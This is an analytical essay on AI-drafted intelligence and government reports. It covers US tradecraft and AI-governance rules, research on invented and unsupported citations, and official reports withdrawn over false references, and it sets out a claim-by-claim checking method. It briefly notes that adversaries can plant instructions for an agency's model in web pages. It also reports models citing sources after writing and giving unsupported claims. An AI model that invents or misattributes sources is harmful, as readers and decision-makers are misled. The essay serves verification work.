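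To meet Standard 5, the model needs information about the reader. Without it, the model will write that developments at the port "could have implications for food security", which is true but does not help the reader. If the request mentions two grain ships and the date by which the ministry must redirect them, the model can address that decision. Usually only an analyst in regular contact with the ministry knows the date or that it has changed.

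Standard 6 largely involves work on the text. A model can move the main message to the top, find contradictions between pages and look for evidence in the file that the draft ignores. It can also compare the key judgments with the body of the paper and list every qualification the judgments omit, which would have been a useful check on the JIC's papers. But good prose can hide a gap in the reasoning, so a reviewer should still check what supports each judgment.

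If a model has access to earlier papers, it can meet much of standard 7 by comparing old and new judgments. Otherwise it can only produce a sentence such as "this is consistent with our previous reporting", the kind of boilerplate ODNI specifically tells analysts to avoid under this standard. ODNI did not foresee that, with AI drafting, a judgment may change without new evidence because the agency switched models or reworded the model's instructions. An analyst has to rule this out before telling readers that the situation has changed.

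Nobody can tell from the document alone whether it meets standard 8, on accuracy. A model's judgment can be precise about likelihood, timing and outcome, and may well be right, but only events will show that. For ODNI, accuracy also includes the reader receiving the message the analyst intended. If a model wrote the judgment and an analyst merely approved it, the analyst may never have had a message in mind. Analysts can avoid this by writing down their own conclusion before they read the model's.

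Image tools make Standard 9 more important than it looks. The Cipher Brief warns that very good visuals can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports. The drawings of mobile laboratories had this effect in 2003, when artists had to make them by hand or on a computer. A reviewer should be able to match every element of a picture to a source, as with a sentence.

To address these difficulties, McMahon proposes adding a paragraph to ICD 203 that would require analysts using generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The proposal rightly holds analysts responsible, but it includes no method for distinguishing an analyst who reached a judgment independently from one who read the model's version and found it convincing. McMahon also notes that standard 1 already covers "methodologies", which could include the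 use of an AI tool, but that analysts may not always know when a tool helped to produce the findings they use.

### Do the standards reward form over accuracy?

Some intelligence professionals think the standards have become too procedural. The article in The Cipher Brief warns that tradecraft could become "performative", a bureaucratic exercise with little connection to the mission. It notes that relevance to the decision-maker is only the fifth of the nine standards, on the sixth page of an eight-page directive, and compares the rules for endnotes to a publisher's style manual.

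McMahon credits Welton Chang, a writer on intelligence performance, with the more basic objection that following tradecraft standards is different from being right. The 2002 Iraq estimate supports Chang's point. Its main conclusions were wrong even though it contained confidence levels and a formal dissent by the State Department's intelligence bureau, two devices whose value Butler later urged the British to consider.

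Defenders of the standards can answer much of this criticism by citing the directive. ODNI tells analysts to make the most accurate judgments they can and not to avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong. It also tells agencies to apply the standards in a way that fits a paper's purpose, deadline and readers, so a two-paragraph warning does not need everything a national estimate does. The directive does not rank the nine standards by importance. A paper that sets out its sources and assumptions also gives others a chance to find mistakes, which readers of the September dossier did not have.

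This is a good defence of what ODNI intended, but accuracy is still hard to measure. A reviewer can count endnotes and look for alternatives on the day of release, but accuracy may take months to judge, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. Reviewers will therefore tend to reward what they can score. The standards probably prevent some errors, particularly lost caveats and hidden assumptions, but this is inferred from past failures rather than measured.

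The standards also leave room for political disputes. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 intelligence products from the past decade retracted or substantially revised. The agency said they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political consideration. Byman, in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, argued that the move deserved close scrutiny. A senior CIA official had dismissed the three papers the agency released, saying they were related to diversity, equity or inclusion, but Byman noted that they dealt with human rights crackdowns, threats to economic development and extremist recruitment. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a paper is objective, so an agency that withdraws one should identify the faulty passages and the standard each one breaks.

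Language models make the criticism about form more serious. Source descriptions, alternatives and a statement of confidence used to take effort to write, so their presence was some evidence that an analyst had done the work. Now that a model can write them, they are no longer evidence of that, and reviewers need to see the work itself. The fully referenced copy that PHIA tells analysts to keep is a good place to start. The Cipher Brief article would add the data given to the AI tool, the prompts and the reasons for choosing the model. A model could fabricate parts of this record too, but a reviewer can open the sources and check whether they support the judgments.

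## Deciding what the model may draft and which AI rules apply

A manager should decide what the model will do before the work starts, because what a reviewer needs to see depends on it. The model could find material, summarise it, draft text for a person to revise, or write the whole document.

| What the model does | What can go wrong | How easily a person can check it | When to allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
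| Finds material | It misses a relevant document, or makes up an answer instead of returning a source | Opening a document exposes a false lead at once; a missing document is much harder to notice | Almost always, if the analyst reads every document the paper will cite |
| Summarises material | It drops a caveat, merges two sources or turns "may" into "will" | Comparing the summary with the original finds most errors, but can take as long as reading the original | When the material is long and the reader can open it, but not when the exact wording is the evidence |
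| Drafts for a person to revise | It reaches a conclusion the evidence does not support and words it well | Most people can check facts and citations; checking the reasoning takes someone who knows the subject | When the analyst has already reached a conclusion and has time to revise properly |
| Writes a document for release without human revision | Any of the above, and the first person who could notice is the reader | Only by testing the system beforehand and auditing samples afterwards | When errors are cheap to correct, the reader knows that nobody checked the text, and waiting for a review would do more harm than the review prevents |

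A bad search can ruin an otherwise sound paper, even though finding material looks like the safest use of a model. Suppose the harbour authority at Port Selin announced its dredging as "maintenance of the approach channel". A search for naval exercises would miss the notice, and checking the draft against its sources later would not reveal the omission. An analyst can test a search by seeing whether it returns documents already known to be relevant, and should also search for evidence against the expected answer.

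Permission to "draft" can mean two different things. An analyst may write down the conclusion and the reasons for it and have the model turn them into prose, which is close to editing. Or the analyst may give the model a folder of reports and ask what they show, which hands over much of the analysis. The manager should specify which is allowed, and this can vary between parts of the same paper. For example, a model might draft the background on Port Selin's history while a person writes the judgment about the navy.

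Drafts meant for revision can also end up being released without review, even if nobody decided to allow it. If one analyst has to revise 40 drafts in an eight-hour day, each draft gets 12 minutes, which is barely enough time to open the sources. An agency in that position should either produce fewer papers or acknowledge that nobody is really revising them.

### A daily press summary and a warning of attack

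Suppose the food ministry wants a summary of press reports about grain ports by seven every morning. The articles are public, each item can link to its source, and the ministry can correct a mistake the next day. A model can write and release the summary on its own if the summary only reports what the articles claim and a label tells readers that nobody checked it. Someone should still compare a few items with the articles each day. That person should also read a newspaper or two, because the comparison will not reveal stories the model left out.

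The main danger is that officials will use the summary for purposes it was not meant for. If one of them cites it in a submission to the minister, an unchecked sentence becomes evidence for a decision. The ministry can prevent this by requiring officials to cite the original article. If a report makes the ministry reconsider where to send its ships, an analyst should take over.

A warning of imminent attack is a harder case. Suppose an intelligence service learns at noon that an armed group may attack Port Selin at six that evening. A model can search the files for the source's earlier reports, translate an intercepted message and fill in a standard form with the time, place and suspected method. The translation should appear beside the original words, because a mistranslated verb could make a boast read like a plan. A person should write the key judgment, since it may depend on a single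 source whose reliability only the source's handler can judge. A named duty officer should then release the warning.

The deadline justifies keeping the warning short, but not leaving out the person. The duty officer can pass on the original report immediately, marked as unconfirmed, and send an assessment an hour later.

How long a review should take depends on how much time the warning gives. Suppose a model drafts 100 warnings, of which five are false, and a ten-minute review catches four of those five. The review prevents four false alarms and delays 95 genuine warnings by ten minutes. The service should also account for the risk that a reviewer mistakenly holds back a genuine warning. If the attack is six hours away, a ten-minute delay matters little compared with an unnecessary evacuation. If missiles will land in 15 minutes, the review uses up two-thirds of the time people have to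 reach shelter, so an automatic alarm makes sense. That alarm should send a fixed message when a well-tested sensor detects a launch, rather than depend on a language model's assessment of conflicting reports.

### Evidence on the quality of AI-drafted reports

Research on language models in intelligence work gives agencies little help in deciding how far to trust a draft. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that most concerned collection and analysis, while far fewer addressed verification, reporting and decision support. Few included evaluation by human analysts, so agencies still mostly lack the trials they would most want to see, in which working analysts use model drafts on real tasks.

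More than 20 of the studies named hallucination, the generation of false information, as a concern. Only one measured its rate across the whole process in a system built for open-source intelligence. That system fetched documents before writing and had a rate of 4 percent, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. If that rate meant that four in every 100 statements were false, and the errors fell at random, a paper with 50 statements would have an 87 percent chance of containing at least one false statement.

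Results also depend heavily on the kind of test. In one benchmark that Palmieri and colleagues discuss, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91 percent of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72 percent. Another benchmark had models follow an analyst's workflow of sorting incoming reports, researching the important ones and drafting a report. No model met analysts' standards for report quality or for describing complex attackers. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and today's models are far more capable, so these results probably understate what a current model can do, but they still show that a high exam score is weak evidence that a model can write a good report.

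The reviewers also found that researchers had tested agentic systems, which choose their own tools and next steps, only under benign conditions. This matters even for the ministry's press summary, because people who want to mislead the ministry or plant instructions for its model can publish web pages too.

Palmieri and colleagues recommend that models help with collection and sorting while analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting. This recommendation is a cautious response to missing evidence and does not show that AI-drafted reports are worse than others. The reviewers selected the studies partly by expert judgment, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set.

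An agency could fill part of the gap itself by giving two groups of analysts the same files and giving only one group a model's draft. Reviewers who do not know which papers began as model drafts could then count the unsupported statements. The agency should record the total time, including corrections, and check months later which judgments were right. US rules issued in 2024 required a realistic test of this general kind for analysis written entirely by AI.

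### The 2024 framework

On 24 October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which set policy on AI in national security. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the detailed rules and covered AI-written intelligence in two places.

The list of prohibited uses included releasing reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without "sufficient warnings" for readers to recognise this. Agencies could therefore release wholly AI-written analysis only if they told readers that AI had written it.

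The framework also presumed that AI was "high-impact" when an agency used it as the sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence. That classification did not prohibit the practice, but it required the agency to take precautions:

- The agency had to assess the system's purpose, benefits and risks, and give up the plan if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks.
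- It had to test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have it evaluated by people who had not helped to develop it.
- It had to train and assess the system's operators and find ways to reduce overreliance.
- It had to make clear which people were accountable, monitor the system regularly and include it in an annual inventory.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive a precaution for up to a year at a time, for example if it would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days.

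A stricter rule barred agencies from removing humans from actions critical to informing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack warning written entirely by AI could have broken this rule even if it was clearly labeled.

The word "solely" was open to interpretation. An agency could claim that a paper was no longer based solely on AI outputs once an analyst had rewritten one paragraph, even if every key judgment came from the model. But the rule concerned the basis of the analysis as well as who wrote the text, so an analyst who relied only on a chatbot's answers would arguably have needed to include the warning even if they wrote the paper in their own words.

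### NSPM-11 and the policy that was due in September

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum does not name the 2024 framework, but "associated guidance" presumably includes it, because officials wrote the framework to carry out NSM-25.

NSPM-11 keeps agency heads accountable for lawful use of AI and calls for rigorous testing. It does not require warning readers about AI-written analysis. The White House left the detailed rules to a later policy on governing AI in national security systems. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue the policy, with a deadline of 3 September. A classified annex was due by the same date.

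The government does not appear to have published such a policy by early December 2026, so there is no public evidence that it has restored the warning. Officials may have issued the policy internally, or included a warning requirement in the classified annex. The policy could also have an unexpected title. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence", so a search for "AI" alone could miss it.

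The choice of committee may affect what the policy covers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established the Committee on National Security Systems to coordinate cyber defences. The secretary of war and the director of national intelligence take part through their chief information officers. These officials know how to secure a network but may not think about what an assessment's readers need to know. NSPM-11 requires them to consult the heads of intelligence agencies, who could raise the issue.

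Agencies have meanwhile gone ahead with AI. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reported that the National Security Agency planned a new mission centre for AI as part of a reorganisation starting in October. The CIA has reorganised its digital directorate and opened an office to deal with technology companies.

### ICD 505 and the bills in Congress

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a separate directive for intelligence agencies, imposes a broader duty to inform readers. Agencies must tell recipients, for example through a watermark, when data was "produced or substantially influenced" by AI. That should cover a model's draft that an analyst revised, provided "data" includes finished papers. Agencies may omit the notice to protect operations, security, or sources and methods.

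ICD 505 also makes staff accountable for analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject its findings. Agencies must keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable and, where relevant, design AI tools so that analysts can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206, the standards on tradecraft and sourcing. Most of the directive does not apply when staff use free public tools unmodified, on the same terms as everyone else, and in line with the law and agency policy. An analyst permitted to use a free chatbot could therefore produce a draft that the notice requirement does not cover.

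It is uncertain how much of ICD 505 still applies. ODNI issued it on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office, and later amended it to reflect his orders on diversity programmes. The directive has its own legal authorities, including the National Security Act, so the end of NSM-25 did not automatically cancel it. But it also requires intelligence agencies to adopt the restrictions in the 2024 framework, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to align their policies with the new approach. Until ODNI clarifies what applies, it is prudent to keep giving the notice.

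ODNI could issue a replacement itself. In March 2026 it was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up adoption of AI and other technology, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026).

Congress could also require a notice by law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* records that Congress included the fiscal year 2026 intelligence authorization in that year's defence act. For fiscal year 2027, Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the House committee approved a bill in July that would establish a chief AI officer for the intelligence community. ICD 505 already requires the director of national intelligence to appoint one, so the bill would mainly give the post a firmer legal basis.

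*Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, reports that the Senate committee's bill for 2027 includes measures on transparency and accountability in the use of AI. Transparency could mean a notice to the reader of each paper or reports to Congress, but reports to Congress would not help someone decide whether to rely on a particular judgment.

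### Rules for civil departments

Civil agencies in the United States follow a different document, OMB memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. It classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Whether an AI-drafted briefing meets that test depends on how much the decision is based on it. M-25-21 is also the best public guide to the missing national security policy, because NSPM-11 calls for the two to be as consistent as appropriate.

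Britain's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, asks civil servants to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. Since September 2024, Australia has required most federal agencies to name officials accountable for AI and to publish a statement on how the agency uses it. The statement is useful to the public but does not show a minister which paragraphs of a submission came from a model.

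All these rules assume that the agency is allowed to put the material into the tool. A notice from the US Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) gives guidance on using AI with classified and controlled information. An analyst should confirm that the material is allowed before choosing what the model will do, because correcting a draft will not undo a leak.

### Did the old rules slow adoption?

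The Trump administration thinks the earlier rules were too burdensome. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it "burdened American AI adoption", and NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". There is a reasonable case for this view. An agency that wanted to try wholly AI-written analysis had to complete a risk assessment, a realistic test, operator training and an inventory entry, and seek an independent evaluation where practicable. A small team might have abandoned a good idea, or waited months while a better model came out. Foreign services may not face similar delays.

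Neither document gives the number of projects the rules delayed or stopped. While the framework was in force, the CIA ran hundreds of AI projects and generated its first AI report. It might have run more without the rules, but they did not prevent large-scale adoption.

Delay is also a much weaker argument against the warning than against the other requirements. Testing a system takes staff and time, whereas a warning takes one sentence, and software at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already fills in a similar label automatically. A warning might make some readers distrust a sound report, but that objection concerns the warning's wording and effects rather than the speed of adoption.

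In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects that NSPM-11 has no equivalent to the old framework's prohibited uses and concrete precautions, which the government removed without a public replacement. EPIC is concerned with privacy and civil liberties, not the quality of analysis, but its argument applies equally to the warning, because a general duty to be accountable does not specify what an analyst should print on the front page.

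Other observers see less of a break. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. In the same article, Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, finds "more continuity than change" but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, even regards NSPM-11 as a move towards caution, because it requires testing and the administration's earlier directives had avoided such restrictions. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), by contrast, describes a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed.

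These readings conflict less than they seem to, because each emphasises different provisions. NSPM-11 calls for more reliable systems, as Klare and Nguyen point out. But a reliable system can still produce a mistaken judgment, and readers have less reason to question it if they do not know that no analyst was involved. On this point, the critics are right that the public rules now have a gap, unless ICD 505 still fills it. Agencies can close the gap without waiting for a new policy, since nothing in NSPM-11 stops them from keeping the 2024 warning and extending it to any paper whose key judgments a model drafted.

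## Checking the sources of a draft

A warning that a model drafted a paper does not identify which sentences are wrong. Someone has to find them before release by comparing the draft with its sources. A hurried reviewer may check only that each link opens, which catches only some invented sources and misses most other faults.

### Five faults in sourcing

| Fault | Example in the Port Selin paper | How a reviewer can detect it | Does it pass a link check? |
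|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A bulletin announcing the exercise, which the navy never issued | The publisher's own list and the archives do not contain it | Sometimes, for example if the link opens the navy's home page |
| Unsupported citation | "The port will close", citing a notice that only stops pilots' leave | The passage is missing or weaker than the draft | Yes |
| Citation attached after writing | A claim from the model's memory that the navy trains there every March, plus a newspaper article the tool found afterwards | Often impossible from the document alone | Yes |
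| Circular reporting | Three news sites and an embassy report that all repeat one harbour official | The accounts share wording, figures or a mistake | Yes |
| Relevant source left out | No mention of a notice announcing dredging on the same dates | Only a new search will find it | Yes, because there is no link to test |

Invented sources often contain real details. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a health report for a Canadian province that allegedly credited real researchers with studies that did not exist. An invented source may also have a real link. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI tool listed a nonexistent article with an identifier that belonged to an unrelated paper. A reviewer therefore has to compare the title, author and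 date on the linked page with those in the footnote.

A citation that doesn't support its claim may be only slightly wrong. The draft may use a number that appears in the source but measures something other than what the draft claims, an error that *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines in papers written by AI research agents. A source can also be out of date. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* mentions an AI answer that still listed Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general after Mark Rutte had taken over. An old article would have confirmed the claim, so a reviewer would have needed to notice the article's date.

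*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "post-rationalization" for when a model answers from memory and then finds a document to cite. In the paper's example, a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It may then cite a document that says so, or one that merely praises Berlin's nightlife. A reader can detect post-rationalization in the second case, because the document does not support the answer, but not in the first, because a model that had relied on the document would have cited it in the same way.

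If the document does support the claim, it is debatable how much this matters. It hardly matters for a simple fact such as Germany's capital, but it matters more for a judgment, because a tool that looks for a document to match a finished sentence will tend to find one that agrees, and nobody will have weighed the documents that disagree. The reviewer can't see inside the model, but can search for those documents.

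Circular reporting makes one source look like several. Curveball's many reports on Iraq are an extreme case. A language model can make the problem worse by citing ten web pages that all copied the same news story. Al Kalbani and colleagues found a related problem in research on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings storms to western Europe. One AI-written summary described the plume as warm and moist, as did several of its source articles. The 1968 paper that first described the plume defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Checking the summary against those articles would not have revealed the mistake, so a reviewer would have had to go back to the original definition to notice it.

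### How often models make these mistakes

The newest results suggest that AI tools with search now invent few sources but still miss many and exaggerate others. In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five tools to find 102 articles on the Spanish plume that human researchers had already collected. Every article the tools named existed, but the best tool found only 42 of the 102, and all five together found 57. The invented article mentioned above came from a sixth search, which the researchers did not score because the tool had used their published list.

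Much of the gap was due to access. When the researchers logged two of the tools in to a university library, one went from 42 articles to 82 and the other from 15 to 79. They ran each tool once on a single topic, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other subjects, but access probably matters there too. An analyst should find out which files and websites a tool could not open before treating a lack of results as evidence that there is nothing to find.

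Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers. The models could search earlier work but not the papers that answered the questions. They claimed 43 times that an earlier paper fully or almost fully answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. Because the questions were chosen to be new, few earlier papers could have been a close match, so the share of wrong claims would probably be lower on ordinary topics. But assessments often deal with new situations too, and a model that exaggerates how well an old report fits a new crisis could mislead readers.

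*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of how often links work and how often the linked pages support the claims. Fourteen models researched questions on the web and wrote reports with citations. Software then matched each claim to its cited page, and another model judged whether the page supported the claim. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. For the weakest model, which was open-source, the pages supported 24 percent.

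When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked. A longer list of sources is therefore a poor reason to trust a report.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. The judge counted every doubtful case as a failure, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to support. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Even so, the gap between working links and supported claims is too large for the scoring alone to explain.

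Part of the reason may be the number of times a research agent rewrites its material. One component searches, another summarises and a third writes the report, a process that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares to a game of telephone. In the three open-source systems studied, components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in roughly 1 to 15 percent of sentences, while a component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62 percent. Analysts can therefore ask for a separate summary of each important source and keep those summaries for the reviewer.

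Somewhat older models still cited web addresses that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Internet Archive had no copy of it. By this measure, 10 models and research agents invented 3 to 13 percent of the addresses they cited. The archive does not hold every page, so some of these may have existed once.

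Asking for more citations can also make sourcing worse. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, write 36 academic-style documents, and found that stricter citation requirements went with more invalid references. A manager who wants better sourcing should ask for a source for each important claim and accept "no source" as an answer, instead of setting a minimum number of citations.

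In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study closer to the daily work of a policy office. In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, affecting 31 percent of answers. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72 percent of its answers, while the other three were below 25 percent, so the average is a poor guide to any one product. ASIS International reported that, on comparable questions, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 percent since an earlier BBC study.

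Earlier in 2025, Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, an automated method for checking whether medical sources support a model's statements, in *Nature Communications*. As Al Kalbani and colleagues summarise it, 50 to 90 percent of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support. The percentage for whole responses is higher because a response with even one unsupported statement is not fully supported.

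In early work on citations attached after writing, Wallat and colleagues (2024) estimated that up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model had not relied on the document it cited. Later research has qualified that estimate. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with better controls. Khan and Bhuyan had a model answer a question from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, but switched its citation from an article about Ledger to the plot of a Batman cartoon.

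The citation moved in this way for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of questions that used Wikipedia, and for 3 percent on a fourth set that used other web pages. The researchers used a small open model, so the rate for today's leading models is unknown. They also found that training models to give correct answers did not make their citations more faithful.

### What guessing rates measure

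AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which the model guessed, out of those it did not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

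A rate of 59 percent means that the model gave false answers to 59 percent of the questions it did not answer correctly, not to 59 percent of all questions. A model with a much lower rate can therefore give more false answers. For example, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the other 20 gives 10 false answers, while one that answers only 30 correctly and guesses wrong on a fifth of the other 70 gives 14.

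The test also does not measure how often a model invents sources or misreports a document an analyst has given it. It is most relevant when the files do not contain the answer, because a model that tends to guess may then fill the gap. An analyst using such a model should explicitly tell it to report missing information and should check uncited statements first.

Web search reduces false content in AI answers but does not eliminate it. On a benchmark of 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming, Claude Opus 4.5 produced false content in about 30 percent of cases with web search and about 60 percent without it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Opus 4.5 performed best in that test in early 2026, but newer models have since replaced it.

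### Official papers with false references

In May 2025 the White House published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies it cited did not exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as an author of one of them, said she had not written it. The report also misused real research. For example, it cited a study by Mariana Figueiro as evidence about children, but Figueiro told NOTUS that the participants were college students and that the report named the wrong journal. The Washington Post then found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the web addresses in the report's citations.

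The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced the faulty references. The health department said that the substance of the report remained the same. This defence is weak because if officials can remove a study without changing the conclusion, either other evidence supported the conclusion or nothing did, and the reader needs to know which. A replacement reference found after publication is also a citation added after the text was written.

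Deloitte's report for the Australian government had the same problem. The employment department had paid about A$440,000 for a review of the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in mid-2025, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed in it that it had used an OpenAI model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

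South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy because it contained false citations. The government had published the draft on 10 April 2026, after the Cabinet approved it, and asked for comments by 10 June. Journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were false, according to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a Stanford research centre. Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026) records that the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* reports that an internal review had confirmed the problem. According to The African Mirror, Malatsi said that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's credibility.

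The World Bank also withdrew a report after journalists asked about nonexistent references, according to Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references*. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a US federal judge found that the health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on nonexistent citations.

In the American, Australian and South African cases, people outside the government found the false references by looking them up, which the authors could have done before publication. Another simple check is to ask the people and organisations named in a draft whether its claims about them are true. In June 2026, the consultancy KPMG withdrew a report on AI after several organisations, including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, denied what it said about their use of the technology, according to *KPMG pulled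 its AI report* (Constantin, 2026).

### Checking a draft claim by claim

The reviewer should work from the claims in the text rather than the reference list, because an accurate reference can be unrelated to the sentence it follows.

1. List the factual claims. A sentence such as "The navy closed the port in March and delayed 12 ships" contains three: that the port closed, that the navy closed it, and that 12 ships were late. Include claims with no citation.
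2. Mark the claims that support a key judgment. To decide, ask whether the judgment would change if the claim were false.
3. Open each source. Confirm that its title, author and date match the citation. If only a summary is available, the claim remains unverified.
4. Find the passage that supports the claim and copy it beside the claim, with the page number. Read the paragraphs around it, because the next sentence may contain an exception.
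5. Compare the strength and the date. Check whether the draft is more certain than the source, covers more people or places, or describes an old situation as current.
6. Trace the claim to its origin. If an article cites a report, open the report. As ICD 206 recommends, cite the most original source that is usable, and count sources with the same origin as one.
7. Search for contrary evidence. Use different words from the draft, and look for other explanations as well as direct denials.

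Suppose the Port Selin draft claims that the navy has closed the harbour every March for four years, and cites three shipping reports. The first report says that the harbour closed in March 2023 and March 2024. The second says that the navy "restricted" traffic in March 2025. The third, from 2026, repeats the first almost word for word. The evidence shows two closures and one restriction, from two sources, and the draft should say so, even though all three links work and all three reports are about naval activity at the port. A search for other reasons for the closures might then turn up the dredging notice.

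The sixth step can be difficult when a source does not say where its information came from. Reviewers can look for the earliest version and for unusual details that several accounts share, such as the same misspelled name. If the origin remains unclear, the draft should not describe the accounts as independent. In intelligence work, the reviewer may have to ask the office that collected the reports whether they come from the same person, because the reports may be worded to protect the source's identity.

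The last step, searching for contrary evidence, needs a time limit because it could go on indefinitely. The reviewer could spend a fixed time on each key judgment, say 20 minutes, and record where they looked. It helps if the reviewer did not write the draft and has not already spent a day reading its account of events.

### How many citations to check

If each citation takes six minutes to check, a draft with 40 citations takes four hours. Managers may therefore suggest checking only a random sample. Whether a sample works depends on what they want to learn from it.

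Suppose 4 of the 40 citations are bad and the reviewer checks 10 at random. The reviewer misses all four only if they are all among the 30 left unchecked. The chance of this is 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37, or about 30 percent. The table shows how the chance changes with sample size.

| Citations checked, out of 40 | Chance of missing all four bad citations | Chance of missing a single bad citation |
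|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 75% |
| 20 | 5% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 38 | 0% | 5% |

Checking a sample of citations can reveal that a draft has many bad ones, but it is a poor way to find one or two. The South African policy had at least six among 67, and a random check of 10 would have missed all six about 36 percent of the time. Academic papers with invented citations also usually contain only a few. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), which audited 111 million references, estimated that about 146,900 invented citations appeared in 2025, spread across many papers.

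A reviewer who finds a bad citation in a sample should check all the other citations before releasing the paper, because the draft may contain more bad ones. If 4 of a draft's 40 citations are bad, a sample of 10 will contain one of them on average, leaving three undetected.

Some claims should always get the full check, regardless of any sample:

- every claim that supports a key judgment, including those without a citation
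- every quotation, and every number that the reader might use in a decision
- every claim that a named person or organisation did something wrong
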